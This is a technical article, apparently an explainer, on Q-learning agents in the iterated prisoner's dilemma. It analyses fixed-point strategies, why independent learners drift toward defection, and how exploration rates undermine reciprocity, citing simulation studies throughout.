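A lower discount factor doesn't help. B is about to cooperate after either CC or CD, so A's Q-values are the same in the two states. If A is impatient enough to defect after CD, it will also defect after CC, where tit-for-tat requires cooperation. Geng and colleagues show that, if both players return to tit-for-tat after a deviation, the Q-value of cooperating minus that of defecting is the same in all four states. With the milder payoffs and no exploration, this difference is (4γ − 1)/(1 − γ²), which is positive when γ is above 1/4 and negative when it is below. Tit-for-tat requires the difference to be positive in two states and negative in the other two.

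At exactly γ = 1/4 the difference is zero, so tit-for-tat is as good a reply to itself as any other strategy, but a learner has no reason to prefer it. Usui and Ueda list this tie as the one exception for tit-for-tat. The tie requires T + S = R + P, which holds for the milder payoffs but not for the standard ones.

They also calculated the best replies to a player who always uses tit-for-tat. With the standard payoffs, the best reply is to cooperate in every state if γ is above 2/3, to alternate between cooperation and defection if γ is between 1/4 and 2/3, and to defect in every state if γ is below 1/4. Suppose A and B take turns learning, starting from tit-for-tat with γ = 0.9. Although each player chooses the best available reply every time, both always defect after three turns. A first learns to cooperate unconditionally, B then learns to exploit this by always defecting, and A responds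 by always defecting too.

This is consistent with the classical view of tit-for-tat as an equilibrium strategy. Two tit-for-tat players who start by cooperating are in Nash equilibrium at γ = 0.9, because neither can gain by deviating from mutual cooperation. A fixed point, however, must prescribe the best action in all four states, including those that the players would reach only after a mistake. This requirement resembles subgame perfection, which requires a strategy to be optimal after every possible history. Usui and Ueda noted the resemblance but expected their own condition to be weaker. Bertrand and colleagues prove that always defect, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift are subgame perfect when they are fixed points.

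### From existence to learning

Usui and Ueda considered only pairs in which both players use the same deterministic strategy, and left open whether two different strategies could form an equilibrium. Meylahn and Schäfer, who also cite Meylahn and Janssen (2022), list the same three symmetric pairs as the only possible equilibria with one round of memory. The classification does not cover strategies that randomise by design. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) extends the method to players with longer memories, who have further possibilities.

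The thresholds also apply only when nobody explores, because random moves shift them. The list of fixed points depends less on the assumption that players take turns. Meylahn and Schäfer point out that if both learners already have the Q-values of a fixed point, the average update is zero even when they learn simultaneously. But taking turns does affect how a pair reaches a fixed point, since each player can finish learning before the other changes.

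The equations do not determine which fixed point a pair will reach. With the milder payoffs and γ = 0.9, all three exist, and once cooperation is under way, two of them are worth four times as much to each player as the third. A Q-learner follows its own estimates, which depend on their initial values and on the states it has visited, rather than comparing the three fixed points and choosing the best.

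Even a single learner facing a fixed opponent can miss the best reply. Usui and Ueda tested this with T = 6, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0, a learning rate of 0.2 and all Q-values starting at zero. Against win-stay, lose-shift, the learner adopted the same strategy at γ = 0.9 and always defect at γ = 0.2, as the theory predicts for a threshold of 2/3. Against grim trigger, whose threshold is 2/5 with these payoffs, it learned grim trigger at γ = 0.2 when it should have learned always defect.

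The correct values after CC were 5.25 for cooperation and 6.25 for defection. But the learner's first defection ended mutual cooperation permanently, so the learner could try defection in that state only once. That single update raised defection's estimated value from 0 to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, where it stayed, far below the value of cooperation. When Usui and Ueda made the opponent choose the wrong action 1% of the time, the pair could return to CC, and the learner came to prefer always defect, as predicted. Q-learning is guaranteed to find the correct values only if the learner keeps trying every action in every state, and a strategy that permanently punishes a defection can prevent this.

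Two learners can spend almost no time playing a strategy even when it is a fixed point. Meylahn and Schäfer simulated pairs under 13,680 combinations of payoffs, discount factors, learning rates and exploration rates. Their grid includes the milder payoffs, divided by 5, for which grim trigger is a fixed point at every discount factor and exploration rate in the grid, according to the formula of Geng and colleagues, which allows for exploration. Meylahn and Schäfer started one run in ten from grim trigger's Q-values, yet across the simulations the learners spent practically no time playing it. This is compatible with the stability that Geng and colleagues proved, because their result describes average updates at small learning rates. At the rates of 0.1 to 0.2 in these simulations, a few unusual rounds can change which action a learner prefers, particularly in the three states where grim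 trigger's Q-values are close together.

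## Why does learning from scratch favour defection?

At γ = 0.9, two learners that remember one round could settle on grim trigger with the standard payoffs, and also on win-stay, lose-shift with the milder ones. From most starting points, however, they learn to always defect. An untrained opponent gives a learner no reason to cooperate, so both begin by moving towards defection. This explains more of the drift than the common explanation that each learner's environment keeps changing because the other is learning too. The changing environment does explain why Q-learning loses its convergence guarantee.

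### What the guarantee requires

Watkins and Dayan proved that a single Q-learner finds the correct Q-values if it keeps trying every action in every state, its learning rate shrinks at a suitable speed, and its environment is stationary. The learning rates must add up to infinity, so that the learner can correct any initial error, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that random variation in the rewards averages out. A rate of 1/n for the nth update of a Q-value meets both requirements. In a stationary environment, the probabilities of the rewards and next states that follow a given action in a given state don't change over time.

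*Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard argument for why learning converges against a fixed opponent. Applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to two tables of Q-values shrinks the largest difference between their entries to at most γ times its previous size. At γ = 0.9, for example, two tables that differ by at most 10 in any entry will then differ by at most 9. Repeating this step makes every table converge to the one with the correct Q-values, and each learning update moves the learner's table towards it on average.

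When the opponent changes its strategy, the correct values in the learner's table change too. With the standard payoffs, after CC, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14 against grim trigger, but cooperating is worth 9 and defecting 10 against always defect. *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Veloso, 2000) calls multi-agent environments inherently non-stationary because the other agents are free to change their behaviour as they learn.

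A's environment changes in jumps, because under ε-greedy exploration a shift in B's Q-values makes no difference to A until it reverses B's preference in some state. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore treat each player as facing a stationary environment at any moment, defined by the other's current strategy. They also note that the pair is Markovian, because the last two actions and both Q-tables determine the probabilities of everything that follows. But A can't see B's table, so the same action in the same state may bring A a different result in round 10,000 than in round 100, with nothing in A's own table to explain the difference.

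A shrinking learning rate makes it harder for a learner to keep up with changes in the other player's behaviour. Suppose B cooperated the first 1,000 times A reached some state and defected the next 1,000 times. If A averages all its experience, it will estimate that B cooperates half the time, although B now always defects. A constant rate of 0.1 gives 90% of the weight to the last 22 experiences, so A adapts quickly. However, its estimates never stop fluctuating, and the convergence guarantee no longer applies.

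None of this favours defection in itself, because an outdated estimate can make cooperation look either worse or better than it is. Among memoryless learners, outdated high estimates kept some pairs cooperating.

### From random play to defection

A learner that starts with a high exploration rate acts almost at random. One that starts with random Q-values plays an arbitrary strategy, but across many such learners, cooperation is equally likely after any pair of actions. With the standard payoffs, defecting against an opponent that cooperates half the time earns an average of (5 + 1)/2 = 3 per round, while cooperating earns (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. With the milder payoffs, cooperating earns 2. Memory and patience don't change this, because a random opponent's next action doesn't depend on what the learner has just done.

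At γ = 0.9, the correct Q-values against a random opponent are 30 for defection and 28.5 for cooperation in every state. Permanent mutual cooperation is also worth 30, so a learner earns as much by defecting against a random opponent as by cooperating with a cooperative one. These earnings last only while the other player keeps cooperating by chance, and that player is also learning that defection has the higher value. As both turn to defection, their payoffs fall from 3 to 1, and the correct Q-values drop to 10 for defection and 9 for cooperation. Neither learner then has a reason to change again, because defection is the best reply to a player that always defects.

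The values fall unevenly. Suppose A has learned the correct values against a random opponent, with α = 0.1, and B then starts defecting in every round. After eight payoffs of 1 in state DD, A's value for defecting there has dropped from 30 to 28.45, just below the 28.5 it still assigns to cooperating. A therefore cooperates and earns 0, which lowers the value of cooperation to 28.35 and puts defection ahead again. One more round of mutual defection reverses the order, so A keeps returning to cooperation as the values fall, earning 0 instead of 1 each time.

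If B also switched in that round, both would earn 3 and the value of cooperation would rise. Bertrand and colleagues use optimistic starting values to lead learners to cooperation in self-play, where both players share a Q-table and switch together. When two separate learners start with Q-values of zero and soon defect on each other, their values rise towards 10 from below, and they hardly ever switch in the same round.

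### Why a trial of cooperation fails

Once both learners have settled on always defect, each has a value of 10 for defection and 9 for cooperation in every state. Suppose A then cooperates for four rounds in a row, while B follows its Q-table and defects. States are written from each learner's own side, so A's CD is B's DC. With the standard payoffs, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the updates are as follows.

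| Round | A's update | B's update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate after DD: 9 → 9 | Defect after DD: 10 → 10.40 |
| 2 | Cooperate after CD: 9 → 9 | Defect after DC: 10 → 10.40 |
| 3 | Cooperate after CD: 9 → 9 | Defect after DC: 10.40 → 10.80 |
| 4 | Cooperate after CD: 9 → 9 | Defect after DC: 10.80 → 11.19 |

A has given up a payoff of 1 in each round and still estimates that cooperation is worth less than defection. B's estimated value for defecting after A has cooperated has risen by more than 1, while its estimate for cooperating in that state is still 9 because B has not tried it. The longer A cooperates, the more B favours defecting in response.

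B can learn to reciprocate only if it happens to cooperate just after A does. At ε = 0.1, exploration leads it to do so 5% of the time. Even then, B earns 3 only if A cooperates again in that same round, which also has a 5% chance because A prefers defection after CD. Starting from mutual defection, A's first cooperation has a 5% chance too, so the whole sequence has a probability of 0.05³, or one in 8,000. Like memoryless learners, B needs several such successes before it prefers cooperation, and each failed attempt in between lowers its estimate of cooperation's value.

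Two learners that are both defecting can establish reciprocity only if both change. Learner A gains from cooperating only if learner B cooperates in return, and B gains from doing so only if A keeps cooperating. As long as one learner keeps defecting, the other correctly learns that cooperating lowers its own payoff.

### Learning against tit-for-tat

A fixed tit-for-tat player already returns cooperation, so only the learner has to change. Suppose A faces such a player and starts with the same values of 10 and 9. If A cooperates once after DD and then defects again, it earns 0, then 5, then 1 in every later round. Its value for defecting after CD therefore rises towards 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. Cooperating after DD is then worth 0 + 0.9 × 14 = 12.6, which is more than the 10 from defecting. Cooperating a second time before defecting is worth 3 + 0.9 × 14 = 15.6, which is more than the 14 from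 defecting at once. Because tit-for-tat always reacts in the same way, A can build up these estimates over many separate trials, however far apart they are.

The threshold of 2/3 that Usui and Ueda found for steady cooperation with the standard payoffs follows from comparing three plans, starting when tit-for-tat is about to cooperate:

| Plan | Discounted total | Standard payoffs, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
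| Always cooperate | R/(1 − γ) | 30 |
| Alternate, starting with defection | (T + γS)/(1 − γ²) | 26.3 |
| Always defect | T + γP/(1 − γ) | 14 |

Against tit-for-tat, always cooperating is at least as good as always defecting if γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which is 1/2 with the standard payoffs. It is at least as good as alternating between defection and cooperation if R(1 + γ) ≥ T + γS, or γ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3 with the same payoffs. The second condition is stricter here because a player who has defected can restore cooperation by accepting S for a single round. With the milder payoffs, both thresholds are 1/4. If tit-for-tat is about to defect, a learner with γ above 2/3 also does best to cooperate. At γ = 0.9, accepting 0 once and cooperating from then on is worth 27, while permanent defection is worth 10.

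The comparison between a fixed reciprocator and another learner as opponents goes back to Sandholm and Crites (1996). *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* trained a variety of Q-learners, some against tit-for-tat and some against another Q-learner. The learners differed in how many past rounds they received as context, how their exploration changed over time, and what type of memory they used. Some used lookup tables over a limited window of past rounds, and others used recurrent neural networks, which can in theory retain information from any earlier round.

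All the Q-learners learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, and all had difficulty against another learner. Those with longer histories, lookup tables and longer exploration schedules did best. Q-learning can therefore find the best reply to a reciprocating opponent in this game, and the difficulty arises when the opponent is also learning.

Sandholm and Crites gave two reasons: the other learner's adaptation made the environment non-stationary, and the other learner had no prior knowledge of the game, such as a policy designed to encourage cooperation. Their comparison can't separate the two, because tit-for-tat differs from an untrained Q-learner in both respects. Its policy never changes, and it reciprocates from the start. Against a fixed opponent that plays at random or always defects, the environment is fully stationary, and a Q-learner that explores enough still learns to defect.

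Barfuss and Meylahn suspect that Sandholm and Crites ran too few rounds with too little exploration to see much cooperation between learners. Longer exploration schedules had an advantage in the original experiment, which is consistent with this. In Barfuss and Meylahn's simulations, learners that updated after every round needed on the order of a million rounds to reach high levels of cooperation.

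### How many starting points lead to cooperation?

To find out how much the starting point matters, one can make the environment stationary again and see where learning leads. Decentralized Q-learning, which Arslan and Yüksel introduced in 2017, does this by dividing play into long batches. Within a batch, both learners keep their strategies fixed, apart from exploration, and estimate Q-values against each other. At the end of the batch, each learner keeps its old strategy with a fixed probability and otherwise switches to the best reply it has found. Because this choice is random, sometimes only one learner switches.

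*Can Decentralized Q-learning learn to collude?* (2024) points out that none of the algorithms previously shown to collude had a convergence guarantee. Decentralized Q-learning is guaranteed to converge in games where the players can reach an equilibrium from any pair of strategies by switching to best replies one player at a time. Meylahn (2024) showed that the iterated prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory is such a game.

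In 2025 Meylahn published a method for calculating how likely such learners are to reach each equilibrium. Every strategy has a best reply, which has its own best reply, and so on. In this game each chain ends in a strategy that is the best reply to itself. As Martucci and colleagues restate the result, learners with random starting strategies reach a given equilibrium with a probability equal to the share of strategies whose chains end there.

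The chains for the two running examples are short enough to work out by hand. The table assumes γ = 0.9 and exploration rare enough to ignore. It also includes the case without random pauses, where both learners switch to their best replies after every batch.

| Payoffs and switching | Always defect | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift | Never settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with pauses | 93.8% | 6.3% | 0% | 0% |
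| Milder, with pauses | 81.3% | 6.3% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Standard, without pauses | 87.9% | 0.4% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Milder, without pauses | 66.0% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 32.0% |

With the standard payoffs, fifteen of the sixteen chains end in always defect, and the other starts and ends at grim trigger. With the milder payoffs, win-stay, lose-shift is the best reply to itself and to its opposite, the strategy that defects after both players chose the same action and cooperates otherwise. In pairs that never settle, the two players swap strategies after each batch. For example, if A always defects and B plays grim trigger, each player's best reply is to copy the other's current strategy, so A switches to grim trigger and B switches to always defect.

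The 1.6% share, or four of the 256 pairs, is also the highest that Barfuss and Meylahn found for win-stay, lose-shift without pauses, whatever the payoffs, discount factor and exploration rate.

Few chains end in cooperation because few strategies make cooperation worthwhile. Only four of the sixteen strategies both cooperate after CC and defect after CD. Against the other twelve, a learner does best to defect whenever the opponent is about to cooperate, just as it does against a random opponent. With the standard payoffs, two of the four, including win-stay-lose-shift, punish too briefly to deter defection, since their punishment lasts only one round. That leaves tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The best reply to tit-for-tat is unconditional cooperation, which the other learner then exploits.

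### Smaller steps, different shares

These percentages depend on learners adopting the whole best reply at once. Barfuss and Meylahn also studied idealised learners that know the exact Q-values against each other's current strategy but move only part of the way towards them at each step. At γ = 0.99, up to 40–50% of random starting points led to win-stay, lose-shift when the learning and exploration rates were both below about 0.1. Their payoffs favoured cooperation, since the gain from defecting on a cooperator, T − R, was a quarter of R − P in one game and half in the other. T − R is a third of R − P in the milder example, but equals R − P in the standard example, where win-stay, lose-shift is not an equilibrium.

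Martucci and colleagues explain the effect of small steps in a simpler game, in which the learners remember only whether both cooperated in the last round and so have four strategies. Where grim trigger and always defect are both equilibria, learners that switch fully to their best reply reach grim trigger from a quarter of starting points and always defect from the rest. When learners move in small steps, the share of starting points that lead to grim trigger can lie anywhere between 1/16 and 3/4, although the best replies are unchanged.

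Suppose again that A always defects and B plays grim trigger. The first learner to change determines the outcome, because their strategies then match. With the standard payoffs and γ = 0.9, cooperating after mutual cooperation is worth 16 more to A than defecting, while defecting in that state is worth only 1 more to B than cooperating. Gradual updates move A's preference faster because its target is further away. By the paper's formula, A changes first and the pair reaches grim trigger from 97% of the starting values with these two strategies, compared with half under full switching. Some other payoffs make B's gap larger than A's, and gradual updating then makes defection more likely.

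This advantage for cooperation depends on exact Q-values for the state that follows mutual cooperation, which the pair rarely visits. At ε = 0.1, A and B go from mutual defection to mutual cooperation about once in 400 rounds. In the next round, B cooperates 95% of the time and usually earns 0, so it soon collects evidence against grim trigger. A cooperates only 5% of the time, or about once in 8,000 rounds, so it rarely gets evidence of the gain of 16. When both update from their own play after every round, B therefore tests its reason for giving up grim trigger nineteen times as often as A tests its reason for adopting it.

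### Non-stationarity against the starting point

In decentralized Q-learning, each learner faces a fixed opponent for as long as it needs to find the best reply, yet most starting points still lead to defection. Usui and Ueda's players also end up defecting when they take turns learning, starting from tit-for-tat. Defection can therefore arise even when the opponent stays fixed while the learner estimates its Q-values. It is enough that each learner adopts the best reply to the other's current strategy, and that the other's initial strategy seldom rewards cooperation.

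An opponent that is also learning lacks the steady reactions that make tit-for-tat easy to learn from. But a changing opponent can also help cooperation, as it does for memoryless learners. Whether two learners move towards cooperation or defection depends on the payoffs they receive as they learn, and against an untrained opponent, defection yields higher payoffs.

Starting conditions also matter in other models of learning. In *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019), each player gradually adjusts its probability of cooperating after the other cooperates and after the other defects. With T = 5, R = 4.5, P = 1 and S = 0, full cooperation and full defection are the only stable outcomes, and which one a pair reaches depends on its initial probabilities. If a pair learns to cooperate from one starting point, it also does so from any starting point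 closer to tit-for-tat. Near the boundary between starting points that lead to cooperation and those that lead to defection, a slight difference in the initial probabilities can change the outcome.

For learners that never stop exploring, the starting point may matter only for a time. Meylahn and Schäfer prove that if the learning rate is small enough, random fluctuations can carry two learners from any starting point to any pair of strategies that are each a best reply to some strategy. They conjecture that the share of time spent in each pair eventually stops depending on where the learners began. Over such long periods, the outcome depends on how well each equilibrium withstands the learners' own exploration.

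## How does exploration affect reciprocity?

A learner has to defect against a cooperator to find out that punishment follows, and cooperate with a defector to find out whether the other player will respond. The other player's state records a defection but not the reason for it, so a reciprocating strategy punishes an experiment as it would an attempt at exploitation. A learner therefore needs exploration to learn reciprocity, but continued exploration keeps disrupting reciprocity after the learner has acquired it.

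### Two players who sometimes slip

Suppose that A and B have settled on their strategies and depart from them only to explore. At ε = 0.1 each slips with probability 0.05. Both act as intended in 0.95² = 90.25% of rounds, exactly one slips in 9.5%, and both slip in 0.25%. The probabilities of the next round then depend only on what the two intend:

| A and B intend | CC follows | CD follows | DC follows | DD follows |
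|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and C | 90.25% | 4.75% | 4.75% | 0.25% |
| C and D | 4.75% | 90.25% | 0.25% | 4.75% |
| D and C | 4.75% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 4.75% |
| D and D | 0.25% | 4.75% | 4.75% | 90.25% |

The players' strategies determine how likely each outcome is after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, so play becomes a Markov chain with four states. *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) sets up this chain for any two memory-one players who err at random. The long-run shares of rounds spent in each state are the shares that one more round of play leaves unchanged.

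Two grim-trigger players intend to cooperate after CC and to defect after anything else. If x is the long-run share of rounds with mutual cooperation, then

x = 0.9025x + 0.0025(1 − x)

which gives x = 0.0025/0.1 = 2.5%. Cooperation lasts about 10 rounds on average before somebody slips, and the pair then needs about 400 rounds to cooperate by accident at the same time.

After every round, two win-stay, lose-shift players intend to make the same move, so their actions differ only when exactly one of them slips, which happens in 9.5% of rounds. After the other 90.5%, both intend to cooperate, and both do so with probability 0.9025. After a mismatch, both intend to defect, so they both cooperate only if both slip, which has probability 0.0025. Mutual cooperation therefore occurs in 0.905 × 0.9025 + 0.095 × 0.0025 = 81.7% of rounds.

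When both players use tit-for-tat, one slip turns steady cooperation into a cycle in which they take turns defecting. If the player about to defect slips next, the pair returns to cooperation, and if the other player slips, the pair falls into mutual defection. These outcomes are equally likely, and one slip also ends mutual defection, so each of the four combinations of moves takes up a quarter of the rounds.

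| Both players use | CC | CD or DC | DD | Average payoff, standard | Average payoff, milder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0.25% | 9.5% | 90.25% | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Grim trigger | 2.5% | 9.5% | 88.0% | 1.19 | 1.22 |
| Tit-for-tat | 25% | 50% | 25% | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 81.7% | 9.5% | 8.8% | 2.78 | 3.59 |

As long as both players keep making errors, how they began makes no difference. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) gives this as a general property of memory-one strategies with errors.

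Two grim-trigger players cooperate less as the exploration rate ε falls. Their share of mutual cooperation is ε/4, or 0.25% at ε = 0.01. At that rate, cooperation lasts about 100 rounds, but restoring it takes about 40,000 because both players must cooperate by accident in the same round. The share for win-stay, lose-shift rises to 98%, while tit-for-tat's stays at 25% at any exploration rate above zero. This is a problem for cooperation under the standard payoffs, where grim trigger is the only cooperative fixed point. Two grim-trigger players who explore in one round out of ten earn hardly more than two players who always defect.

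### A smaller reward for cooperating

Exploration also changes what the learners estimate. A learner's rewards include the results of the other player's slips, so its Q-values settle at different levels from those of a game without exploration. (The learner's own future slips do not enter, because of the maximum in the update.)

Under win-stay, lose-shift with the milder payoffs and γ = 0.9, the other player intends to cooperate after CC or DD, and a learner who cooperates earns 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 on average. After CD or DC the other player intends to defect, and a learner who also defects earns 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.2 on average. Being in one of the first two states is therefore worth 2.6 more than being in one of the other two. Without exploration, the difference would be 3.

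The learner's choice also has less influence on which kind of state comes next. After CC, cooperating leads to a good state 95% of the time, while defecting does so 5% of the time, when the other learner defects in the same round. The difference is 90 percentage points instead of 100. Defecting earns 1 more immediately, so the advantage of cooperating is 0.9 × 0.9 × 2.6 − 1 = 1.1, down from 1.7. For an exploration rate ε, the advantage is γ(1 − ε)(3 − 4ε) − 1. At γ = 0.9, it falls to zero at ε = 1/3, and win-stay, lose-shift stops being a fixed point.

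The same calculation for grim trigger with the standard payoffs gives a limit of about ε = 0.38. The next table shows how much better each strategy's preferred action is than the alternative after mutual cooperation, at γ = 0.9.

| ε | Win-stay, lose-shift (milder) | Grim trigger (standard) | Always defect (standard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 16.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 7.8 | 1.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 1.10 |
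| 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.15 |
| 0.4 | No fixed point | No fixed point | 1.20 |

Defection's lead grows slightly under the standard payoffs, because defecting gains more against an opponent that slips into cooperation. Under the milder payoffs, the lead stays at exactly 1. These limits help explain why Bharadwaj and colleagues' learners always defected after training at ε = 0.5 with the standard payoffs. At that rate, neither grim trigger nor win-stay, lose-shift is a fixed point, so the learners had no reciprocal strategy to settle on, however long they trained.

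Grim trigger can also fail because learners become too forgiving. With the milder payoffs, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, a learner who keeps cooperating after a breakdown gives up 1 per round, but each round there is a 10% chance that the other cooperates by chance and both return to CC. That chance is worth 1.04, slightly more than the learner gives up. The best reply to grim trigger is then unconditional cooperation, which the other learner can exploit. With these payoffs, grim trigger is not a fixed point between ε = 1/6 and ε = 1/3, but it is one again at somewhat higher rates.

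A small lead is also easier to overturn. At ε = 0.1 and with the milder payoffs, a learner with the correct values for win-stay, lose-shift values cooperating after CC at 36.8 and defecting at 35.7. If it cooperates and the other learner defects by accident, it earns 0, and at α = 0.1 its value for cooperating drops to 36.2. If the same thing happens the next time it is in that state, the value falls just below that of defecting, and the learner then defects after mutual cooperation, at least until it tries cooperating again.

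Bertrand and colleagues found that cooperation disappeared at high exploration rates in shared-table self-play. They used the investment game with g = 1.8 and γ = 0.6, with 100 runs of 2,000 rounds for each combination of learning and exploration rates. Cooperation was likely when both rates were low, but no run achieved it at ε = 0.4 (0.2 in their notation). They attribute this to win-stay, lose-shift no longer being a fixed point. With these payoffs, however, it still satisfies the Bellman equation as a fixed point up to about ε = 0.51. At ε = 0.4, cooperation's lead over defection is 15% of what it is without exploration, so random fluctuations are a more likely cause.

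### Exploring at a constant rate

A learner that never stops exploring keeps testing every entry in its table, so it can correct outdated estimates and leave mutual defection if the opportunity arises. But its exploration also keeps provoking punishment. With the milder payoffs, two win-stay, lose-shift players at ε = 0.1 earn 3.59 per round, when they would earn 4 if they stopped exploring.

Lowering the exploration rate reduces this loss, but the learners then find out much less about the states they rarely visit. In such a pair, a learner at ε = 0.1 cooperates after CD about once in 420 rounds. At ε = 0.01 it does so about once in 40,000, because both the state and departures from the strategy are rarer. A learner that needs a dozen such trials to correct an estimate gets them within about 5,000 rounds at the higher rate and half a million at the lower.

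A constant but low exploration rate can therefore leave a pair where it started for a very long time. Meylahn and Schäfer started pairs of learners from ten different sets of Q-values and ran them for 200 million rounds. At the lowest learning and exploration rates, the shares of time that the pairs spent in the main strategies still differed by more than five percentage points. The exploration rate needed to erase the influence of the starting point was roughly proportional to γ/α, so slow and patient learners need to explore more. For this reason, the main simulations used only rates of at least 0.1. Meylahn and Schäfer's formula for when win-stay, lose-shift outlasts always defect also contains ε, and learners that explore more must be more patient to satisfy it.

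Schaefer found a similar effect of exploration at lower rates. The simulations paired learners with separate tables and one round of memory, at constant learning and exploration rates between 0.01 and 0.1. They covered 150,000 parameter combinations, with 100 games of a million rounds for each. Schaefer counted a pair's learned strategies as cooperative only if the players would leave mutual defection on their own and neither would receive S more than half the time. Two grim-trigger players fail this test, and Schaefer found no comparably clear pattern when unforgiving strategies were included.

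To predict where cooperation begins, Schaefer drew on replicator dynamics, a model of how strategies spread through a population. The model gives a ratio of the pull towards cooperation to the pull towards defection, which depends on the payoffs and the discount factor. In the simulations, cooperative strategies started to appear when this ratio passed a threshold proportional to the exploration rate, ε. If exploration doubles while the learning rate and discount factor stay the same, the payoffs have to favour cooperation twice as strongly by this measure. Schaefer estimated the constant of proportionality from the same simulations and had no theory to derive it from, so the rule is best read as a summary of what the learners did. The rule also held with pessimistic starting values, though the learners cooperated less.

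Results from other games are similar. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025), which studies problems such as drivers choosing routes, cites earlier work reporting that constant exploration rates up to 0.1 can lead to collaboration, and that smaller rates do so more often.

### Letting exploration decline

Many experiments start with frequent exploration and reduce it over time. The learners gather most of their evidence early, and exploratory moves later become less likely to disrupt what they have learned. How much they discover depends on how quickly exploration declines, which may be why Sandholm and Crites had more success with longer schedules.

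Suppose ε starts at 0.1 and shrinks by 0.1% every round, and both learners begin by defecting. On average, they will both try cooperation in the same round only 1.25 times over the entire game. The chance sequence through which B can discover that reciprocating pays has a probability of one in 8,000 at a constant ε of 0.1. With the shrinking ε, it happens an average of 0.04 times per game, or about once in 24 games. If ε shrinks a hundred times more slowly, the average is still only about four times per game, but this gives the learners some evidence that reciprocity is possible.

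After about 6,900 rounds of the faster schedule, the exploration rate ε has dropped to 0.0001. Two grim-trigger players who are cooperating at that point have a 90% chance of never defecting by accident. Two who are defecting have about a 1 in 800,000 chance of ever cooperating by accident in the same round. The decline in ε keeps each pair in the outcome it has already reached, even though both pairs play the same strategy.

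*Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves a general version of this for firms that set prices by Q-learning. If the exploration probabilities of all future rounds add up to a finite number, the firms are certain to stop experimenting eventually. If their Q-values favour a common price strongly enough when they stop, they charge it forever. The proof takes those Q-values as given, although they depend on the earlier exploration.

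With a schedule of ε = 1/t, where t is the round number, the exploration probabilities sum to infinity, so each player keeps exploring forever. But the chance that both depart from their strategies in the same round is 1/(4t²), which sums to only about 0.41 over the whole game. If two players use grim trigger, a departure by one of them eventually ends their cooperation, and the simultaneous departures that could restart it stop occurring. Two win-stay, lose-shift players recover from a single departure without needing another, so their share of mutual cooperation approaches 100% under the same schedule.

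Cooperation that survives a decline in exploration need not be reciprocal. Once a cooperating pair stops exploring, each learner updates only one entry in its table, the one for cooperating after CC. The entries that determine how it would respond to a defection no longer change and may be badly out of date. Meylahn and Schäfer mention economists who regard cooperation found in this way as an artefact of vanishing exploration. Forcing one player to defect after training and observing the other's response would show whether a given pair punishes defection.

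Shared learning makes it easier to reach reciprocity when exploration declines over time. Bertrand and colleagues trained a deep Q-network, which estimates Q-values with a neural network instead of a table, against a random opponent for 500 iterations. The network then played against itself while the exploration rate ε fell from 1 to 0.02. It started from always defect and reached win-stay, lose-shift after about 6,000 iterations. As with a shared table, both players changed strategy together.

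Independent learners may also belong to people with different interests. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) treats the choice of learning parameters as a game between the designers of pricing algorithms. Reducing exploration over time was not a best response. In the game's only symmetric pure-strategy equilibrium, the designers chose fixed parameters, and prices were noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. If this result carries over to the prisoner's dilemma, protecting cooperation by reducing exploration over time would require both designers to choose a schedule that at least one of them would prefer to change.

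### Nine hundred agents with one policy

*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) studied exploration in a much larger group. It placed 900 agents on a 30 × 30 grid, where each played the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. The agents were not independent learners, because they all acted from a single deep Q-network and trained it with their pooled experience. Each agent's state was its own last action and its neighbours' last actions.

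The payoffs were R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + D and S = −D, with D between 0.1 and 0.4. At D = 1/3, these are the payoffs of the milder example in different units. The agents explored by the softmax rule, in which a temperature parameter controls how random their choices are. The temperature fell steadily over 95,000 rounds of training, and Weng and Lee measured the strength of exploration by the average temperature over the first half of that decline. They then switched learning off, fixed the temperature at 0.1 and recorded how often the agents cooperated over 5,000 rounds. Each result is an average of 30 runs.

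Cooperation fell steadily as either exploration or D increased. At D = 0.25, it remained fairly high up to an exploration strength of about 0.2 and then dropped. Grids of 1,600 and 2,500 agents showed the same decline. The Q-values stayed within bounds, so the training had converged. But the average difference between the Q-values of cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero, so the resulting policy barely distinguished the two actions.

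Weng and Lee blame the shared network, which has to fit the experience of agents in very different situations. To test this, they randomly divided the agents into ten groups of 90, each with its own network, and found the largest D at which cooperation stayed above a chosen level. This limit fell steadily as exploration increased with one network, but with ten it fell at first and then partly recovered. However, the chosen level was 55% for the single network and only 15% for the ten, because the groups cooperated much less to begin with. Using separate networks made cooperation less sensitive to exploration, but cooperation remained uncommon. Adding both the current temperature and training progress to each agent's state worked better, and cooperation then held steady or rose slightly as exploration increased.

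It is less certain that the damage comes entirely from training. Weng and Lee repeated the evaluation at a temperature of 1, which they describe as greedy play without exploration, but a higher temperature makes choices more random under their softmax formula. If one action's Q-value is 0.1 higher than the other's, an agent picks it 73% of the time at a temperature of 0.1 and only 52% of the time at a temperature of 1.

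The design also limits what the agents could have learned about reciprocity. Each agent chooses one action per round for all four neighbours, so it cannot punish a neighbour that defected without also defecting against the other three.

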